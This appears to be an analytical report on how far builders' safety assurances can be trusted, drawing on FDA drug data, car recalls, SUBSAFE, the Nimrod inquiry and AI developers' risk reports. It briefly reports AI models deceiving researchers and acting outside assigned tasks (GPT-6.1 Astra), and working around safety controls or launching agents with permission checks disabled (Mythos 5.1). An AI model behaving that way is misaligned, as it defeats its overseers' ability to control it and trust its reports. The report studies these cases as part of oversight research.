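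Outside review of the August report was limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could have requested an external review but did not. Anthropic did use its own model, Claude, to compare the section on misalignment with internal records, and it published the resulting criticism that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Publishing this was candid, but the review was not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own product.

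### When developers declined to vouch for a model

Developers do not always reach a favourable verdict. Anthropic has repeatedly applied stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's capabilities (*System Card*, 2026). By August it had a somewhat stronger model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. That decision is weaker evidence of caution, since Model 2 may have been unsuitable as a product.

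The clearest case is OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI gave up a valuable model, since it was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

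This makes OpenAI's favourable verdicts somewhat more informative. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when another failure would have been unusually damaging. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The tests had also produced obvious signs of trouble, so the decision provides no evidence about what OpenAI would do in the harder case of a model that behaves well in every test but might still be dangerous.

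### Why outcomes can't settle the question

Nobody can score these verdicts as they can Waymo's injury record, because the harms they concern are supposed to be extremely rare. Suppose one person thinks each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another thinks it is 1 in 100. The first would put the chance of twelve developers working for five years without a catastrophe at 94%, and the second at 55%. Such a clean record would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the first person's estimate by only about 1.7. Even that figure assumes that the developers' risks are independent and that models stay much the same for five years.

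METR based its confidence in Opus 4.6 partly on weeks of public use without a major incident (METR, 2026). That is good evidence that the model doesn't often cause serious harm, but it can't show whether the risk of catastrophe is small or negligible.

Some of the claims behind a verdict can be checked much sooner. Outsiders could find out whether filters were running on every platform, or whether a model could do something its developer had ruled out. Minor incidents also happen often enough to count. Through monitoring, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety controls, or launched other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million. If every developer published such rates for each model, using the same definitions, outsiders could see whether the problem was growing, although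 the rates would omit any incidents the monitors missed.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York will also require published frameworks from 1 January 2027. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office.

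A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to keep the framework vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear what would violate such a promise. Independent audits could help if auditors can examine a company's systems as well as its documents. Anthropic's policies in 2025 said its models had filters against biological weapons, but the filters were off on the contractors' platforms, and an auditor would have had to send a forbidden question through one of those platforms to find out.

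## How often assurances fail across many products

There are hardly any outcomes against which to check verdicts on AI models, but other industries have long records on thousands of products. To find out how often assurances fail, researchers must first list every product of a given kind, then check what happened to each. They have done this well for new drugs in the United States, where between a quarter and a third later needed a major safety action but only one or two in 100 left the market for safety reasons. The evidence on car recalls is much poorer, and there is almost none on AI companies' promises.

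### New drugs after approval

Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, and published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 2017. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety* reported that 71 of the drugs, or 32%, later had at least one safety event. An event was a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), or a public FDA announcement about a new risk. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) lists 123 events over a median of 11.7 years: 61 boxed warnings, 59 announcements and only 3 withdrawals.

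Two of the three withdrawn drugs, the painkiller Bextra and the bowel drug Zelnorm, raised the risk of heart trouble. The third, the psoriasis drug Raptiva, caused a rare and deadly brain infection. Vioxx isn't in the sample because the FDA approved it in 1999.

The size and length of approval trials help explain why problems appeared late. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, according to earlier work by the Yale members of the team. By the rule of three, a trial of 1,000 patients without a single case of some harm rules out only a rate above about 3 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, as many as about 3,000 could still suffer that harm.

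In a newer and larger study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues followed 560 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019, including those from the earlier study's period. The FDA took a safety action on 130 of them, or 23%, over a median of 12.1 years. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* puts safety withdrawals at 1.4%, almost exactly the earlier rate. The follow-up periods are similar, so the drop from 32% to 23% means either that the later drugs had fewer problems or that the two teams counted warnings somewhat differently.

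The definition of an event can matter far more than that. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on indirect evidence such as shrinking tumours. It also counts ordinary additions to the "warnings and precautions" section of the label as events.

| Drugs followed | What counted as a safety event | Share with an event |
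|---|---|---|
| 222 new drugs, 2001–2010 | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or public announcement | 32% |
| | Withdrawal only | 1.4% |
| 560 new drugs, 2001–2019 | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or public announcement | 23% |
| | Withdrawal only | 1.4% |
| 52 cancer drugs with early approval, 2011–2020 | Any of the above or a new ordinary warning | 69% |
| | New boxed warning only | 12% |
| | Withdrawal only | 3.8% |

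The figure for the cancer drugs ranges from 3.8% to 69% depending on the definition, so both their makers and someone who wanted to alarm the public could find a number to quote. The middle definition is probably the most useful for most purposes, because a boxed warning means doctors should reconsider who gets the drug, while an extra precaution in a long list may change very little. The length of follow-up also matters. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal over 25 years, and only half of the new boxed warnings came within the first seven.

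### What the drug figures measure

These rates reflect the judgment of both the maker and the regulator. A drug enters the sample only if its maker thought it safe enough to submit and the FDA agreed, so the sample excludes torcetrapib and every drug that the FDA turned down. Suppose companies say that 300 drugs are safe, but 100 have a serious hidden problem, and the regulator rejects 40 of those 100 and no others. Then 60 of the 260 approved drugs, or 23%, would have a serious problem, although the companies' assurances had failed 33% of the time. The regulator's habits also affect the result. Downing's team found more safety events among drugs that the FDA had approved close to its deadline, and fewer among those it had approved in under 200 days, perhaps because their makers had sent clearer evidence.

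A safety action also requires somebody to notice the harm. Reporting of side effects in the United States is mostly voluntary, and critics cited by KFF Health News consider the reports late and incomplete. Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases went much longer before their first safety action. These drugs may be safer, but they also have few users, and a harm that affects one patient in 5,000 may never show up among 2,000.

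For the same reason, a high rate can be a sign of good monitoring. Among the cancer drugs, Mooghali and colleagues found safety actions for 12 of the 13 whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for those analyses because it was already worried about the drugs, but it may also have found more problems because it monitored them more closely.

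The bigger difficulty is that the rates mix known risks with unknown ones. A company that said nothing about brain infections because it had never seen one gave no assurance about them, and its failure was not knowing about the risk. Japanese records help separate the two. Since 2013, companies applying to sell a new drug in Japan have had to file a plan listing its established risks and those they only suspect. Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka (2025), in *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns in Japanese Risk Management Plans*, compared the first plans for 38 drugs with the plans eight years later.

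The first plans listed 155 established risks and 119 suspected ones. After eight years, 14 of the suspected risks had become established, and the plans had gained 29 established risks that had not been on either list. So the company had already suspected only about a third of the 43 newly established risks.

None of the other 105 suspected risks had been cleared. Ishiguro and colleagues point out that Japan has no criteria for removing a risk from a plan, and that about 80% of the extra studies companies do after approval have no comparison group, which makes it hard to tell whether the drug caused a problem. A company could therefore truthfully say after eight years that most of its suspected risks remain unproven. The study also left out drugs that lost their approval or went off sale within the eight years, which may have been the worst failures. Confirming a risk doesn't show that an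 assurance about it was false, since the company may have said only that doctors could manage it.

### Studies that the maker pays for

Drug makers rest their assurances largely on studies they have paid for. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared such studies with ones funded in other ways. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

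Part of this gap could arise without bias, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, and they often know more about those drugs than anyone else does. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* summarizes another of the review's findings, which this wouldn't explain. Conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others. Readers can avoid at least that part of the bias by reading the results tables instead of the conclusions.

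The result on harms matters most for assurances about safety, and it is the weakest in the review. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on harms, but the interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so they might do so a third less often or almost three times as often. The abstract of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* calls the harms results "similar", but it bases this on four papers and grades the evidence as very low in quality, so it would be more accurate to say that nobody knows whether the results differ.

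### Car recalls that need a second recall

When a carmaker announces a recall, it assures owners that the repair will remove a danger it has admitted. Recalls are a better test than drug approvals in one respect, because every recall concerns a known risk. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* reports 1,073 American recalls in 2024, covering over 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. A researcher could follow each recall for five years and count how many needed a second one, but no official count seems to exist.

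The closest evidence is a government audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA’s Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018). It covers 1,384 recalls of light passenger vehicles between 2012 and 2016. NHTSA staff logged 24 concerns that a repair might not work, 18 of them after complaints from car owners. Staff proposed investigating five of these, and their managers refused all five. The agency opened seven other investigations into repairs but didn't record what prompted them.

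Together these make 31 doubtful repairs, or about 2% of the recalls. But this counts only those NHTSA noticed, and the agency generally didn't question a repair unless it had some reason to think it inadequate. The auditors also estimated that about one recall file in ten lacked legally required documents on the repair.

One case suggests that a low count can miss many failures. In April 2015 a driver complained that a rear axle had broken and the car had rolled over, after a recall repair meant to prevent that. NHTSA had already received 40 similar complaints, and managers had told staff not to act on more unless they saw something "dramatic". This time the agency had 22 repaired vehicles inspected, and 6 had compromised axles. If those 22 were typical, the repair had failed in between 11% and 50% of the repaired vehicles. NHTSA did not open an investigation or record why.

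A sound repair can also leave people in danger if it doesn't reach every affected vehicle. Carmakers reported that only 60% to 70% of recalled vehicles were repaired, and NHTSA did not verify those figures. Some recalls are also too small. A 2009 recall for faulty brake lights covered 8,012 vehicles, and five years later the manufacturer extended it to 2.4 million.

Sometimes a recall repair fails because the mechanic made a mistake. Dealership Guy's *Ford issues new recalls for more than 125k vehicles over faulty prior repairs* describes four Ford recalls of vehicles that dealers may have repaired wrongly the first time, including 10,742 pickup trucks that could shift into reverse or neutral by themselves. Hughes (2026) reports in *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right, Has To Re-Recall Over 387,000 Vehicles* that Ford recalled over 387,000 vehicles for a second time in June 2026. These cases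 and Waymo's repeated recalls show that second recalls happen, but not how often. AutoSoftToday's *Reworked Software Recalls*, an anonymous online list of 353 software recalls that supposedly needed more than one attempt, doesn't give a rate either, because it omits the total number of software recalls. Many of its entries also show no earlier attempt.

### AI companies' promises

AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, mostly in 2023, including to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In the best-known scorecard for AI, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored 16 companies. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple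 lowest, at 13%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The abstract gives the average score as 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company met more than two of the three items. Even if the other five companies had each met two, the average would have been only about 21%.

A company got a point if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item described, so 53% is not the share of promises kept. A company that guarded its model weights well but didn't disclose this got no point for it, even though there are decent security reasons not to disclose it. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents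 the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many because they didn't make models that produce either.

The commitments were also so vague that two of the researchers, scoring separately, disagreed on about a quarter of the items before resolving their differences. The companies had never promised to publish most of this information, so a low score may reflect secrecy more than neglect.

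SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks have the same limit. There is very little data on outcomes, and no study seems to have taken a full list of AI developers' safety promises and checked what happened afterwards. Someone could start such a list now by recording each promise on the day a company makes it and setting a date to check it.

### From a sample rate to a starting estimate

Suppose the FDA has just approved a new drug. Its trials showed possible signs of liver damage, and the company says regular blood tests will catch the problem in time. An outsider who knows nothing else about the drug wants to estimate how likely the FDA is to take major action over liver damage within five years.

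The best available rate comes from Doernberg and colleagues. Of 396 drugs that the FDA approved after a 2008 change in its powers, 57 (14%) had a safety action within five years. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate might be anywhere from 11% to 18%.

That rate covers every kind of danger, but the outsider is asking about one that the company already suspected. In the Japanese plans, about a third of the newly established risks had been under suspicion at approval. A third of 14% is about 5%, which covers all of a drug's suspected risks together. The average Japanese drug had three, so the chance for a single one would be about 1.5%. But a risk that the company felt it had to address in public is probably more serious than the average suspected risk, which is a reason to stay closer to 5%. The estimate should also be higher because some harm goes undetected. If the FDA acts within five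 years on only half of the dangers that deserve it, a real problem is twice as likely as FDA action.

So the outsider might start at around 5% and regard anything between 1% and 10% as defensible. The steps behind this estimate mix data from two countries and two definitions of failure, and a specialist could improve each step. Still, a rough starting estimate is better than none. NASA's managers disregarded the failure rate of earlier rockets, which they could have used as a starting point.

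The outsider shouldn't lower the 5% just because the company sounds confident. The makers of all 396 drugs had told the FDA that their products were safe enough to sell, so the rate already accounts for ordinary assurances. The outsider should adjust the estimate for information that sets this drug apart, such as a large trial that tested patients' livers every month, or a record of the company stopping earlier drugs over similar signs.

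Nobody can yet do the same calculation for a new AI model, because there is no sample from which to estimate the first number. Using the 14% from medicine would be hard to justify. Most AI models are released to the public without a regulator's approval, which would tend to make that rate too low. But developers' verdicts concern catastrophes, which are far rarer than boxed warnings, and this would make the rate much too high.

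## Which organizational conditions separate justified confidence from overconfidence

An outsider who can't judge a risk directly can often learn more about the organization that vouches for it. Someone who can't tell whether a rocket seal will hold can still ask who tested it, who paid the testers and who could have stopped the launch. The best evidence that such conditions matter comes from an experiment in India, where pollution auditors reported far more honestly once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. The evidence for most other recommended conditions is a small number of case histories.

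### The cases side by side

The table compares thirteen assurances on seven conditions. A dagger marks a cell where the assurance failed or misled people despite a favourable condition, or where things went well despite an unfavourable one. Torcetrapib counts as going well because the trial's monitoring board caught Pfizer's mistake before the drug went on sale. Two rows have no daggers because nobody knows how those assurances turned out.

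| Assurance and result | Independent check | Stop authority | Outcome measure | Bad news reached those who decide | Feedback | Cost of admitting a problem | Changed since testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle booster seals (failed) | No | Contractor, which gave it up† | Ring damage† | No | After each flight† | High | Yes: colder launch |
| Shuttle flight software (no crew lost) | Yes, within the contractor | Unclear | Errors found | Yes | Fast | Low | Often†, but retested |
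| Vioxx after VIGOR (failed) | Compromised | Over the trial only | Heart attacks† | Yes† | Slow | High | No† |
| Torcetrapib (wrong, caught before sale) | Yes | Board advised, Pfizer complied | Deaths | Yes | During the trial | High† | No |
| Toyota floor mats (false) | NHTSA, on Toyota's data | Recall only | Complaints and crashes† | Yes† | Slow | High | No† |
| Toyota electronic throttle (unsettled) | NASA, partly on Toyota's data | Recall only | Unverified complaints | Unclear | Slow | High | Unclear |
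| Tesla's attention warnings (inadequate, according to NHTSA) | Only after crashes | Recall only | Crashes, not by road type | Yes† | Fast† | High | Often |
| Waymo's injury record (held so far) | Partial: public data | Internal | Injury crashes | Yes | Fast | High† | Often† |
| Waymo's fixes (incidents recurred) | Only after incidents | Internal, used twice† | Violations, no published rate | Yes† | Fast† | High | Yes: the fix itself |
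| Meta on teenagers (narrower than people heard) | No | No | Survey, unpublished† | Yes† | Fast† | High | Often |
| ChatGPT "mitigated" (unclear) | Clinicians OpenAI recruited | Internal | None: responses only | Partly | Fast on responses | High | Often |
| OpenAI's isolated tests (failed) | No | Unclear who held it | None: alerts only | No | Slow: 11 days | Moderate | Yes |
| Anthropic's biological filters (wrong, no clear misuse found) | Not on the affected platforms | Internal | None: logging was off | No | Slow: almost a year | Moderate | Nobody checked |

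In five of the eight assurances that turned out badly, the people in charge already knew about the problem. Merck's head of research wrote about the heart risk himself, and Toyota's executives saw a presentation on sticking pedals. In other cases, including the booster seals and OpenAI's tests, the bad news never reached the top, which is how commissions and journalists often explain disasters.

Almost every builder had a lot to lose by admitting a problem, so that doesn't separate the good assurances from the bad well either. Independent checks separate them best. When builders gave the eight bad assurances, none had been thoroughly checked by people who didn't depend on the builder for pay or data. The Shuttle's software is an awkward case, because its testers worked for the same contractor as its programmers.

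Anyone who fills in such a table knows how each case ended, and it is easy to call a board "compromised" after its trial has gone wrong. The cases can therefore suggest which conditions matter, but testing those suggestions requires evidence from outside these cases.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed certificates, which they could lose for false reports, and couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all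 the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement with the regulator's help. They put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings. Staff from independent engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a fifth of the measurements, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

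Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the same plants were measured again, 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors seem to have made up numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest people. Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

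If auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit, these figures mean that they passed about 65% of the readings that were really over it under the old rules and about 14% under the new ones. By Bayes' rule, a pass then multiplied the odds that a reading was within the limit by about 1.5 before the reform and about 7 after it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms only as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed, but they argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and if nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can bribe even an auditor it didn't choose. Accurate reports also had consequences in Gujarat, where the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of these plants in the year before the study. Honest auditors might achieve much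 less where nobody acts on their findings.

The method also needs something a second person can measure, such as smoke, which an engineer can sample again. Nobody can check an AI developer's verdict that catastrophic risk is "low" this way, but the method would work for some of the narrower claims behind that verdict, such as whether a filter is running.

### SUBSAFE

The American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's account in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. The exact cause is unknown, but the Navy thinks that at least one pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. The submarine had about 3,000 joints of that type, and at its last overhaul the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship.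 Of those tested, 14% were substandard. The Navy had not checked the rest, although at that rate more than 400 of the submarine's joints may have been bad.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a deliberately narrow programme. It covers only whether a submarine will stay watertight and whether it can recover from flooding, and leaves fire, weapons and the reactor to others. However good the work on a part was, the Navy won't certify it without a written record of the material, the work and the tests. Any later repair inside the certified area needs new records, so that the certificate still matches the submarine's condition.

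Three offices take part in certifying each submarine. A programme manager runs the work and answers for its cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and decides on any exceptions, and a safety office audits the result. The manager presents the evidence in front of representatives of the other two, and any of the three can stop the process until a problem is resolved. A manager who is running late therefore can't waive a standard alone, as NASA's booster manager did when he waived his own launch constraint before six consecutive flights.

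Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the next four decades it lost only the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and had not been certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. Thresher Base, a submarine veterans' group, reports that the Navy had still not lost a certified submarine 50 years after the programme began. At the old rate it would have lost about 17 in that time, so chance can't explain the difference.

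The programme may not be the only reason losses fell, though. Submarines improved in many ways after 1915, and some earlier losses had causes that SUBSAFE doesn't address, such as the Stickleback's 1958 collision with a surface ship. The separation of powers also can't explain the whole record, because the safety office became independent only in 1985, 22 years after the programme started.

Events around that time are better evidence for the audits than the count of losses is. Inspectors had begun to find defects in certified systems, and a panel of senior engineers then reviewed the whole programme. The panel found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and that people were starting to treat standards as goals. The same drift had led NASA to accept burned seals, but the Navy discovered it without losing a submarine. The source is an admiral praising his own programme,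 but he had no obvious reason to invent this part.

Sullivan also mentioned that many designers and senior managers go to sea on each submarine's first trials. Sharing the danger gives them a strong reason to be careful and suggests that they believe what they sign. They can still be wrong, as Merck's scientists were about Vioxx, which they took themselves.

### An independent adviser who did not read the reports

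On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely overflowed and touched a very hot pipe. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had compiled a safety case for the fleet, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

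The safety case listed the danger from the pipe as Hazard H73, but nobody assessed it properly. The summary of the official inquiry, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", including this one, and deliberately didn't tell the ministry how many there were. The ministry's team later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports. The ministry was also supposed to appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the whole case, but never properly did.

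Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. But engineers had added another hot duct in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the air force used the fleet much more heavily from the late 1990s. Much of the clean record therefore dated from before the Nimrod had the features that destroyed this aircraft.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, described the case to nuclear engineers in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He recalled that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case and that few people there knew it existed. The contractor handed it over during a slide presentation. Auditors of military safety cases tended to check whether staff had followed the procedure, not whether the aircraft was safe. An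 inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that railway auditors would "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what was happening on the ground.

His proposals show that making assessors more independent can mean they know less about what they assess. He wanted the armed services to write safety cases themselves, with a large role for pilots and maintenance crews, because outside consultants often knew little about the aircraft and some had never seen one. He also wanted an independent authority to oversee airworthiness. In *Nimrod Review* (2009), a short public statement, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the one for that authority. The two proposals are compatible if people who know the aircraft write the safety case and people outside the project judge it.

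The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. That may be right, but by then everyone knew which of the many listed hazards to look for. The criticism that QinetiQ did not read the report it was supposed to check does not depend on hindsight.

### Safety work that can't find danger

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for the problem with activities like the Nimrod's sign-off, which make people more confident that a system is safe without giving them good grounds for that confidence. The people doing such work may be honest and hard-working, hold every meeting and fill in every form, and still have no real chance of discovering a danger.

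One way to check whether safety work could reveal a danger is to ask, before it begins, what result would lower anyone's confidence and how likely that result would be if the danger were real. OpenAI's trial of its flattering model with a small group of users fails this test, because flattery tends to please users. The study that Toyota's lawyers commissioned also fails, to the extent that it examined only cars that had never accelerated unintentionally. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* used a more formal version of the test, grading each body of evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation of a claim to disconfirmation. Safety work that fails this test deserves the fourth grade, "mixed or neutral", however much effort went into it.

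Expert opinion can create the same false confidence. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that analysts trust a risk estimate more when it comes from experts, when several experts contribute and when they follow a formal method. All three raise confidence whether or not the experts can judge the risk, and with rare catastrophes, experts have usually had no chance to learn from being wrong.

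Safety cases are especially prone to this because the people who write them set out to show that something is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes writing one as motivated reasoning and recommends assigning other people to find the gaps. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk cases" for a similar reason, though he still considers the method invaluable. In a podcast episode, *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*, the safety researcher Drew Rae gives the best argument for writing them. He argues that any company that controls a hazard is already claiming, at least implicitly, that its system is safe enough, and that writing the claim down lets a regulator challenge it.

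Rae also notes that hardly anyone has tested whether safety cases prevent accidents. Most favourable accounts come from people invested in the method, and most unfavourable ones from critics who pick an accident where a safety case existed. A proper comparison would be difficult because major accidents are rare and companies seldom share their safety cases.

### Can good organization make complex systems safe?

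In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley began to study organizations that had very few serious accidents despite countless opportunities for them. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and called them high reliability organizations. Staff at all of them trained constantly, watched one another's work, and in an emergency let whoever knew most make the decision, regardless of rank. The organizations also made it easy to admit mistakes. Researchers in this school often tell the story of a seaman on a carrier who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. His commanders diverted the aircraft already in the air until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him at a ceremony.

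The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that some systems are so complex that small faults interact in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly coupled that one step follows another before anyone can intervene. He expected such systems to have occasional disasters even under excellent managers. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity, much as the leak test for the Shuttle's joints blew holes in the putty that protected them. Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organization, because unforeseen faults require people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

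In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls, although no weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, a record that seemed to support the high reliability school. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was wrongly wired at an airfield in Wisconsin, where it sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. Sagan also found that commanders had strong reasons to explain such events away, so the organization learned less from them than it could have.

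Both theories are hard to refute. A follower of Perrow can attribute a long run without accidents to luck or decide that the system wasn't so tightly coupled, and a follower of the Berkeley school can respond to an accident by saying that the organization was never highly reliable. The Berkeley researchers also chose organizations with good records, which may make good practice look more effective than it is. Studying only disasters has the opposite problem, because it makes good practice look ineffective.

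The two sides disagree mainly about whether good organization can almost eliminate accidents, and less about whether it reduces them. SUBSAFE is evidence that it reduces them. Submarines are complex and tightly coupled, yet losses fell sharply, though the Navy limited its promise to flooding and recovery. Sagan's close calls are a good reason to doubt that organization can almost eliminate accidents, and builders' most reassuring statements tend to be claims of that kind. NASA's managers, for example, put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000. If Perrow is even partly right, a builder can do everything an outside reviewer asks and still be wrong about a figure like that, because the fatal combination of faults may be one nobody has imagined.

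### How strong the evidence is for each condition

Favourable conditions tend to occur together. A careful organization is more likely to invite outside checks, retest after changes and listen to worried engineers. Its good record may be due to any of these or to its staff being careful in other ways, so another organization that copied one of its arrangements might gain nothing. Only the Gujarat experiment separates the effect of an arrangement from the character of the organizations that would choose it. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) argue in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that their field has no empirical basis for preferring one way of managing safety to another. Pollution audits are a partial exception. The ranking below starts with the strongest evidence, but the rest of it is a judgement about fairly weak evidence.

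1. Independent checks have the best support, because a randomized experiment showed that they made reports more honest and factories cleaner. The causal evidence covers auditors whom the factory neither chose nor paid and whose work somebody rechecked. It doesn't extend to a firm that merely has the title of independent adviser.

2. Outcome measures were part of the same experiment, since the repeat visits measured the pollution itself. Duflo and colleagues also have some evidence that paying for accuracy improved the reports further, but they did not randomize that part separately. A good measure is little use if the builder keeps it private, as Meta did with its survey.

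3. Fast feedback helps people learn how far to trust their own judgement. Weather forecasters are the standard example. When American forecasters say there is a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, and they find out within a day whether they were right. They also have excellent data and models, so speed may not be the main cause. The booster managers had feedback after every flight and drew the wrong lesson from it.

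4. Retesting after a change rests mainly on logic, since a test result describes only the version somebody tested. The Nimrod's added ducts and the Waymo release that began passing school buses show how the problem arises. Nobody seems to have measured how many failures retesting prevents, and it would not have helped with Vioxx, which was the same drug throughout.

5. Stop authority has SUBSAFE's record in its favour. But the Navy introduced new design standards, record-keeping and audits under the same programme, so no one can say how much the power to stop certification added. The authority is also worthless if its holder is afraid to use it, as Thiokol was on the night before Challenger's launch.

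6. A low cost of admitting problems makes people report more of them. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, found that better-led hospital nursing teams reported more medication errors, apparently because the nurses were less afraid to speak up. It is a plausible step from there to more accurate assurances, but her study didn't test it, and the cases here can't, because the cost was high in nearly all of them.

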